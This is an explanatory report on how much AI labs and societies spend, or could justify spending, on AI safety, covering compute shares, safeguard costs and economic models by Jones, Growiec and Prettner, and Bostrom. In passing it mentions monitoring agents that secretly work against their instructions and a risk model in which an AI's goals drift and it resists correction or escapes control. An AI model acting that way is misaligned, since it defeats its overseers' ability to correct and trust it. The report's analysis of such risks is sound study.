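Research fell to about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, but the amount spent on it almost certainly rose. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, so about $8 billion would have gone to research, compared with $5 billion in 2024.

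Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025. Anthropic later reported total compute spending of $7.3 billion in its registration statement, and the 38 percent that went to customers comes to just under $2.8 billion. The close match is some reason to trust Epoch AI's similar estimate for OpenAI.

Anthropic's accounts have a different gap, because the 73 percent of compute that did not go to paying customers in early 2026 included more than research. Up to $640 million, or 7 percent, paid for free access to Claude, and an unknown amount went to Anthropic's own everyday use of its models. All these shares measure dollars instead of chips, so they may misstate how the machines are divided if some uses run on cheaper hardware.

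None of the accounts lists safety separately. The only direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. About 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates to 13–20 July.

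The 6 percent figure understates safety work in one respect, because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. It also covers only research compute, which presumably leaves out the safeguards that run whenever a customer uses Claude. Gan adds that the figure depends on best-effort labels, and a week in which one large safety experiment started or finished could differ considerably from the next.

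News reports differ on what a second number, 12 percent, measures. Soni says 12 percent of the research that AI itself carried out was on safety, while EconoTimes says AI-led work used 12 percent of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, which supports Soni's version.

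If the July share of 6 percent had held throughout the first half of 2026, it would have come to about $360 million of the $5.93 billion for those six months. This figure is rough because the $5.93 billion includes internal use that isn't research. It is about 4 percent of Anthropic's whole compute bill and more than twice what Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety in all of 2025.

### What safety work does with compute

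Safety researchers use compute to train small or deliberately flawed models, study how models work internally and run the same test thousands of times. Before a release, testers need compute to search for dangerous abilities and for ways around the model's restrictions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes more compute. After release, safeguards use compute to scan the model's inputs and outputs.

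Some of these uses could run on spare capacity more easily than others. An experiment can wait until three in the morning, when fewer customers are awake. A safeguard that checks customers' requests has to run at the same time as the requests, so it needs the most compute in the busiest hour, when chips are scarcest.

The best-known measurements of how much compute such safeguards use are for Anthropic's input and output classifiers, smaller models that look for dangerous content in a user's request and in the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version raised the compute needed to serve a model by 23.7 percent. In January 2026, Anthropic put the increase for a newer version at about 1 percent. The newer version uses the model's own internal signals to check all traffic with little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that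 needs more.

On a serving bill of $2.38 billion for half a year, an extra 23.7 percent would be $564 million and an extra 1 percent would be $24 million. Better engineering therefore cut the cost of this safeguard far more than any plausible surplus of chips could have. The cost of other safeguards may not fall as far. Classifiers look for fairly specific content, while checking whether an agent is quietly working against its instructions may need a model nearly as capable as the agent.

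Anthropic already does some of this checking on its own agents, screening every action before allowing it. In August it made more than a billion screening decisions and blocked one action in 47,000, or a little over 21,000 in total. The published figures don't include what the screening cost, which a funder or regulator would need to know to ask other companies to do the same.

### Researchers outside the laboratories

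Most outside researchers can't use a laboratory's chips, so they rent their own or apply for time on public machines. After the 30 percent rise in rental prices, a fixed compute grant buys 23 percent fewer hours. Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the laboratories' expansion has probably made compute scarcer for outside researchers who study their models.

Nvidia has promised $250 million of compute over five years for safety research in the UK. That is a large gift for the field, but it averages $50 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every day in the first half of 2026. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI used as a typical rental price for 2024, $50 million would rent about 2,850 H100s for a year. It would rent fewer at today's higher prices.

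Public schemes are similar in scale. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine the British government offers to AI researchers, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100's generation, and scientists in every field compete for time on it. By comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The American government's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, also gives researchers time on public and donated machines.

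Outside researchers may still lack something else more than compute. *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (Musser et al., 2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that most did not regard compute as their main constraint. More of them would have spent extra money on hiring than on chips. But they answered before ChatGPT made very large models the main object of study, and few worked on safety, so the finding is weak evidence about safety researchers in 2026.

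Extra compute would at least give outsiders worthwhile models to study. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A university group with enough chips could therefore study models close to the frontier without an AI lab's permission, though not the closed models that most customers use.

### Looking for idle chips

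If computing power were really plentiful, rental prices would fall for chips of the same quality, laboratories would drop their usage limits, and buyers would cancel contracts or struggle to find anyone to take over their unused capacity. The most direct evidence would be logs showing chips switched on but idle, but laboratories don't publish them.

xAI is the clearest case of a laboratory with more compute than it wanted. In 2026 it agreed to rent out its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic rented it and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Using Colossus 1 for safety research would have cost xAI the rent Anthropic was willing to pay for it.

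Some chips do sit unused because nobody has installed them yet. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The remaining 4 to 8 million can't run safety experiments or serve customers until they are installed.

Spare computing power is more likely to exist during daily quiet periods. A laboratory that buys enough chips for its busiest hour has some left over at other times. However, Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, so research can use the chips when customer demand falls, and a safety experiment at night would usually displace another experiment. Outsiders can't tell how much computing time is left unused.

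A larger surplus could appear in 2027 or later. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic must book much of its capacity before it knows how much customers will use. The biggest contracts differ a good deal in how easily it could get out of them, as Tom's Hardware sets out:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
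|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |

Anthropic owes the Google and Amazon minimums even if it doesn't use the chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Revenue grew 45 percent that quarter, after more than doubling in the second quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand is close to saturation. A single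 slower quarter is weak evidence for that, and thezvi expects growth to pick up again.

If demand stalled, chips under these contracts would be close to free goods, because Anthropic would owe the same fees whether they ran safety experiments or sat idle. But Anthropic could also get rid of the surplus by giving notice to SpaceXAI, cutting prices to attract more customers or training a larger model. Safety researchers would get cheap compute only if they had experiments ready before the company did one of these things.

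The same slump would probably lower Anthropic's share price and reduce the donations described in the previous section. Compute would then be cheapest when outside safety groups had the least money to hire people who could use it.

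## Estimating how much safety spending a society could justify

Spending on safety can be worthwhile even when money and chips are scarce, if it removes a large enough danger. Governments routinely make similar decisions when they judge whether a motorway barrier or a limit on a pollutant would prevent enough deaths to justify its cost.

The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people would give up for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 of pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work. Together they would give up $10 million to prevent one death on average, which is roughly the figure that American agencies use.

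### The short calculation

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied the same figure to the chance that AI kills everyone. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his starting point fits on one line:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

America's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, is about $85,000 per person. By this estimate, people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. If the risk falls within the next two decades, they could spread the payments over 20 years at $5,000 a year. That is nearly 6 percent of GDP, which Jones rounds down to 5 percent.

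The calculation counts only the deaths of people alive now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think this is the right basis for government policy. They point out that arguments based on the vast number of possible future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which a democratic government cannot ask for. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

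Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic killed about 1.3 million Americans, and he puts the mortality risk at roughly 0.3 percent. Staying at home and closing businesses cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP. If a country gave up that much to address a 0.3 percent risk, it might reasonably give up a similar amount to address a 1 percent risk from AI.

The comparison with Covid-19 is weaker than the calculation. Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount to spend on the pandemic, which was short, whereas the AI spending he considers would continue for a decade or two. The 1.3 million deaths also happened despite the precautions, so people were responding to a larger risk than the death toll suggests. And people who stayed at home were partly protecting themselves, while a taxpayer who funds AI safety gets almost none of the benefit of their own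 contribution.

A sceptic may think that 1 percent is far too high. The short calculation is easy to repeat for smaller risks, here with 340 million Americans and payments over 20 years:

| Extinction risk | Value of removing it, per person | Per person per year | Share of GDP | US total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5.9% | $1.7 trillion |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $500 | 0.6% | $170 billion |
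| 0.01% | $1,000 | $50 | 0.06% | $17 billion |

A risk of 0.01 percent no longer justifies spending whole percentage points of GDP. But $17 billion a year is still about 20 times the combined total of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 and the cost of a year of Anthropic's safety research compute at its July 2026 share. So someone who puts the risk that low could still think society spends too little.

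Every figure in the table is an upper limit, because it gives the value of removing the whole risk, which no one knows how to do at any price. Deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the short calculation incomplete because it lacks this estimate.

### Jones's model

To fill the gap, Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

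u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction, or utility, that the person gets from consumption now, *δ(x)* is the probability of extinction after spending *x* on safety, and *V* is the value of the rest of their life if they survive. The discount factor *β* reduces *V* slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety reduces consumption now but improves the person's chance of survival.

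The best amount is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones rearranges this into a form that is easier to fill with numbers. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, then:

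s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and Jones suggests at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. Multiplying the three (0.01 × 1 percent × 180) gives 1.8 percent, so spending about that share of GDP would be worthwhile.

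For fuller results he needs to say how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk is *δ₀*, *φ* is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and *α* sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline case, the starting risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. That lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent.

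Jones then varies one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk, ten years) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
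| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Better technology for reducing risk can lower the best amount to spend. At 80 percent effectiveness, that amount is below the baseline because it takes less spending to remove most of the risk. The last row adds a future population as large as today's. Jones counts each future life from birth, which makes it worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so adding these lives triples the value at stake.

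He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, so it rarely fell in between. This is because a life is worth so many years of consumption that if the first dollar is worth spending, many more usually are too.

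Recommended spending is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, it falls to zero once the starting risk drops below about 0.24 percent, so a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would spend nothing. Cutting either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its baseline value also brings recommended spending to zero.

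### A problem with the model's results

The baseline recommendation costs far more than the safety it buys is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American, and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. By Jones's own short calculation, removing the entire 1 percent would be worth only $100,000.

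The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the benefit in years of consumption but treats a sacrifice that lasts ten years as if it lasted one. That makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. When both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

After this correction, large budgets can still be justified, but only by a much larger risk. Over a ten-year period, the 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones recommends for a risk of 0.5 percent would require a risk of 5 percent, and the 15.8 percent would require a risk of 10 percent. The risk below which no spending is justified rises from 0.24 percent to about 2.4 percent. In most of the simulations, the best amount to spend would be zero, since none of them starts with a risk above 2 percent.

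Jones has given two simpler summaries of his findings. Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year. In the August slides, Jones calls $100 billion "straightforward to justify". The corrected model supports neither figure at a 1 percent risk, but either could still be right if the first few hundred billion dollars do more good than he assumes in his baseline.

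### Is effectiveness anything more than a guess?

Jones has no measurement of how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, so he tries values from 0 to 99 percent. One participant in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of his paper, asked what Jones assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The participant also worried that a sudden $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, given how often people in the field accuse each other of making the danger worse. This can't happen in Jones's model, because it assumes that risk can only fall as spending rises.

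Without that measurement, analysts can still calculate a switching value, which here is how effective the spending would have to be to pay for itself. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. A programme costing $1 billion a year for 20 years would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0006 percentage points.

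| Starting risk | Share of the risk that $1 billion a year must remove | Share that $100 billion a year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 6% | More than all of it |

If the risk is 1 percent, spending a billion dollars a year looks easy to justify, since it has to remove only about one part in 1,700 of that risk. Jones's baseline implies that it would achieve only about 40 percent of the required reduction. But his curve describes the effect of spending whole years of GDP, and it is probably too pessimistic about the first billions, which would presumably go to the most promising work first, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

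The decision is much harder at $100 billion a year. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would have to believe the money could remove more than half of it. Even someone who puts it at 1 percent would have to believe the money could remove 6 percent of it, which is a lot to expect from a field that can't yet show how much risk any of its projects has removed. A funder has to judge the smaller programme by indirect evidence, such as whether a safeguard stops attacks in tests, because nobody can observe a change of 0.0006 percentage points in the chance of extinction.

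A high willingness to pay for safety doesn't create useful projects to fund. Spending $100 billion a year would come to $100 million for each of the field's roughly 1,000 full-time workers. How quickly the field could turn more money into useful work is a separate question from how much that work would be worth.

Jones would probably reply that caution includes more than research grants. The 4 percent of GDP that America gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost output, which didn't require finding worthwhile projects to fund. In his slides, he suggests slowing down or concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. A country could give up a large sum that way without hiring any researchers, though it would have to count what people lose by waiting for the technology.

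In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) finds the main conclusion "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests treating each national government as the buyer, on behalf of its citizens. The table counts only American lives, but the same reduction in risk would protect everyone, so a programme that fails the test for the United States alone could pass it easily if other countries shared the cost.

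### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks what to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. They then work out how much people should pay to remove the risk.

The model concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. A benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, chooses between two futures. In one, humans keep making the important decisions and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI makes those decisions and consumption grows by 30 percent a year, but with probability *p* the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everybody dies at once.

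Let *W₀* be the total welfare of the slow future and *W_A* that of the fast one if all goes well, both with later years discounted. The planner is indifferent when:

W₀ = (1 − p) · W_A, which gives p = 1 − W₀ / W_A

If the fast future were twice as good as the slow one, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. How much better it is depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, θ (theta). At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Growiec and Prettner get these limits:

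| Risk aversion θ | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and in the baseline case people today already have more than 99 percent of the utility they could ever get from consumption. The planner accepts hardly any risk because 30 percent growth can add very little utility, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

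The baseline limit of 0.28 percent is not very reliable because it depends heavily on the assumed survival minimum. The model assigns zero utility both to being dead and to living on the bare minimum needed to survive. Present welfare therefore depends on how far above that minimum people live, and the published results imply that they consume about 47,000 times as much. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be about $1.20 a year. If it were $1,200, which is still very low, the limit would rise to about 9 percent.

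The model also leaves out the possibility that AI could help people live longer. In earlier work that he summarises in his slides, Jones found that even very risk-averse people would accept a 25 percent risk of being killed by AI if it also halved death rates from other causes. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

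In the second half of their analysis, they assume that nobody can stop AI development and estimate what share of consumption people would give up to make it safe. They report results only for θ = 1, since at higher values the planner would give up nearly everything. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. To prevent certain extinction after 100 years, the planner would give up 92 percent.

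Those shares are less extreme than they sound because the planner's economy grows by 30 percent a year. People who give up 87.5 percent of their consumption live on an eighth of what they would otherwise have had, which at that rate of growth puts them only about seven years behind. The early years would still be terrible, since few people could live on an eighth of their present income. The shares reflect the value of a very rich future and can't be used to set next year's budget. They are less sensitive to the survival minimum than the 0.28 percent limit is, though. With the minimum at $1,200, the payment for removing a 10 percent risk falls only from 87.5 to about 75 percent of consumption.

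### Small risks and the end of everyone

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks to individuals. Using it for extinction extends it beyond such risks in at least two ways, which have opposite effects on the estimate.

The one-line calculation is most reliable for small risks, because the sums it gives for larger ones can be more than people have. A worker who would accept $1,000 less pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Even at a risk of 1 percent, the sum is $100,000, which many households don't have. Unlike the one-line calculation, Jones's model allows for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more than the last.

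Extinction is also worse than the same number of separate deaths. After an ordinary disaster, survivors raise children, rebuild and remember the dead. Growiec and Prettner cite work in evolutionary theory suggesting that people should fear a risk that strikes everyone together more than an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. If so, $10 million per life is too low.

Actual government spending suggests a lower figure. According to Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, Chevalier found that what society pays to protect itself from asteroids implies a value of only about $750,000 per life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $7,500 per person. Spread over 20 years, this comes to 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or nearly $130 billion a year for the United States.

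Asteroid budgets may not reveal what people want, because governments may neglect rare disasters. If so, the low figure is another example of the mistake that Jones wants to correct. The figure is still useful as a stress test. Dividing the value of life by 13 weakens the case for AI safety spending about as much as cutting the risk from 1 percent to 0.08 percent.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

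Jones calls his 1 percent conservative. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, and the mean was above 10 percent.

Other estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Growiec and Prettner collected several, mostly from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI:

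| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | Over 95% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 50% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting | 0.38% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% |

Many of these figures are remarks from interviews, and they don't all cover the same outcomes. Some are for extinction by 2100, while others include futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control. Jones needs the chance of extinction within a decade or two, so to use a figure for the whole century, he would have to decide how much of the risk falls early.

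Growiec and Prettner show where people might disagree by splitting the risk into four steps. Transformative AI has to arrive (*p₁*) and take over the important decisions (*p₂*). Then either its goals are wrong from the start (*p₃*), or they begin well but go wrong later and the AI resists correction (*p₄*):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who gives each step an even chance gets 19 percent, while someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely gets a tiny number even if they expect AI's goals to be hard to get right. Nobody has surveyed experts on the separate steps, so the values Growiec and Prettner assign to particular people are only illustrative. They also cite research that found two camps among experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that may escape control. The split came partly from how familiar people were with the main arguments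 about AI safety.

The split reveals a weakness in their claim that, even at LeCun's estimate, society should pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year. That calculation starts after AI has already taken over and uses a risk of about 2 percent from then on. But in their illustration of LeCun's view, takeover itself has a probability of only 0.5 percent, which is why his overall figure is around 0.01 percent. For anyone who shares his view, the last row of the short calculation applies, where removing the risk is worth about 0.06 percent of GDP a year.

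A funder who doesn't know whom to believe can average the risk estimates, but has to weight each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a finance ministry is 90 percent confident that the risk is 0.01 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The average is 0.51 percent, and removing that risk would be worth about $51,000 per person. The high estimate accounts for nearly all of that value, even though the ministry thinks it is probably wrong.

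The sceptic can fairly object that this lets any sufficiently alarming claim dominate the budget. Whether it does depends on how much weight the claim deserves. If the ministry gives the 5 percent estimate a weight of 1 percent instead of 10, the value of removing the risk falls to about $6,000 per person, or 0.35 percent of GDP a year over two decades.

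## Weighing the cost of slower development

Besides spending money on safety, a society can be cautious by having laboratories train or release their models later. People then lose the benefits they would have had from getting the models sooner, and no donation can make up for that loss. For example, if AI would have cured a disease in 2029 but a delay postpones the cure until 2031, no amount of funding in 2031 can save the people who died of it in 2030.

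How much is lost by developing AI more slowly depends mostly on whose welfare counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated that reducing risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His assumptions 23 years later imply that the same reduction is worth a delay of about five months.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and he supposes that an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than 10 trillion fewer lives. If people could live as computer simulations, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹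 lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that safety should come before speed, even though these numbers seem to favor hurrying. A delay shortens a future that could last billions of years by a tiny fraction, while extinction eliminates all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The figure is easy to check. Suppose the future lasts *T* years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it. A delay of *d* years that raises this probability by one percentage point breaks even when:

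(p + 0.01)(T − d) = pT, which gives d = 0.01T / (p + 0.01)

If the future lasts a billion years and *p* is 99 percent, *d* is exactly 10 million years. If *p* is 90 percent, *d* is 11 million years. The estimate is cautious, because galaxies last several billion years. It also implies that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The calculation gives a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. If future value is instead discounted at a yearly rate ρ, each year of delay loses about a fraction ρ of it, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about 0.01/ρ years of delay. That is one year at a discount rate of 1 percent and four months at 3 percent. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral questions, but governments routinely discount future benefits, and a finance ministry that does so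 can't use the 10-million-year figure.

The total also includes people who will exist only if humanity survives. For someone who cares only about people already alive, Bostrom thought the right balance between speed and safety depended on whether those people could live to see the benefits of new technology. If they couldn't, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If the technology might let them live far longer, someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives.

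### Counting people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, against the harm of delay. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

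The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that medicine developed by superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The 97 percent limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

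Few people propose never launching at all, so the more useful model is about when to launch. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400), *p₀* the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The average person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time *t*, are:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

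The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below this level, waiting loses more life than it saves. The table gives some of the resulting delays, and its last column is calculated from the expression above.

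| Fall in risk per year of safety work | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Plentiful money might get more safety work out of each year, which can lengthen or shorten the best delay depending on how dangerous the system is to begin with. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, and extra funding means each year of work cuts the remaining risk by 50 percent instead of 10. The best delay then grows from 8 months to 2.6 years, because waiting achieves more, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 3.4 percent. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the same funding shortens the best delay from 13.8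 years to 4.6.

The delays also depend heavily on how people value distant years. With a starting risk of 50 percent and an improvement of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a 3 percent discount rate added, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the extra centuries of life no longer count for much. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

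In a fuller version, Bostrom lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first four months or so, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10 percent.

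Those gains are also a reason to reach that stage sooner. If it is ten years away and the planner can choose how fast to get there, the best plan at the same starting risk is to skip the ten years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. For example, a temporary ban could become permanent, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden, more dangerous jump when it ends.

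### One year's delay under two views

Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and that another year of safety work would lower this to 9 percent. If civilisation would otherwise last a billion years, the delay loses one of those years but raises the chance of getting the rest from 90 to 91 percent. For someone who counts all future people, that is an expected gain of almost 10 million years of civilisation.

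Someone who counts only existing people, on Bostrom's 2026 assumptions, gets 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years per person from launching now. Waiting gives each person 0.99 years on average before the launch, and 97.53 percent of people survive to see it:

0.99 + 0.9753 × 0.91 × 1,400 = 1,243.5

The average person loses more than 16 years of life because of the delay, so launching now is better on this view. Each of the last two rows of the table changes one assumption.

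| Whose years count | Expected years, launch now | Expected years, launch in a year | Smallest cut in risk that justifies the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future people | 900,000,000 | 909,999,999 | 0.0000001 points |
| Existing people, Bostrom's assumptions | 1,260 | 1,243.5 | 2.2 points |
| Existing people, today's actual death rate | 1,260 | 1,265 | 0.6 points |
| Existing people, AI adds only 20 years of life | 54.0 | 54.2 | 0.6 points |

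Both views favour waiting if a year of safety work lowers the risk by more than 2.2 percentage points. Below that, only the view that counts future generations still favours waiting, and it does so for almost any improvement.

The third row replaces Bostrom's simplified death rate with the actual one, which matters a great deal for short delays. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people with decades left to live don't die in the next year. His model therefore overstates the deaths caused by a one-year delay about threefold. With the actual rate, waiting a year for a one-point reduction in risk is slightly better even for people alive now. The correction is smaller for delays of several decades, because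 today's population would age and die at a higher rate.

Averages also hide a conflict between existing people. In this example, a person gains from the delay only if their chance of dying during the year is below about 1.2 percent. In rich countries, that is true of most people under about 65 but not of most people much older. Bostrom argues more generally that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually mean a shorter delay.

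### How much risk is growth worth?

The calculations so far have valued AI mainly for the extra years of life it might bring. Jones (2023) starts with higher consumption instead. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, examines how much risk to accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones's later work on safety budgets considered how much to pay for lower risk.

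In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. People should keep using AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

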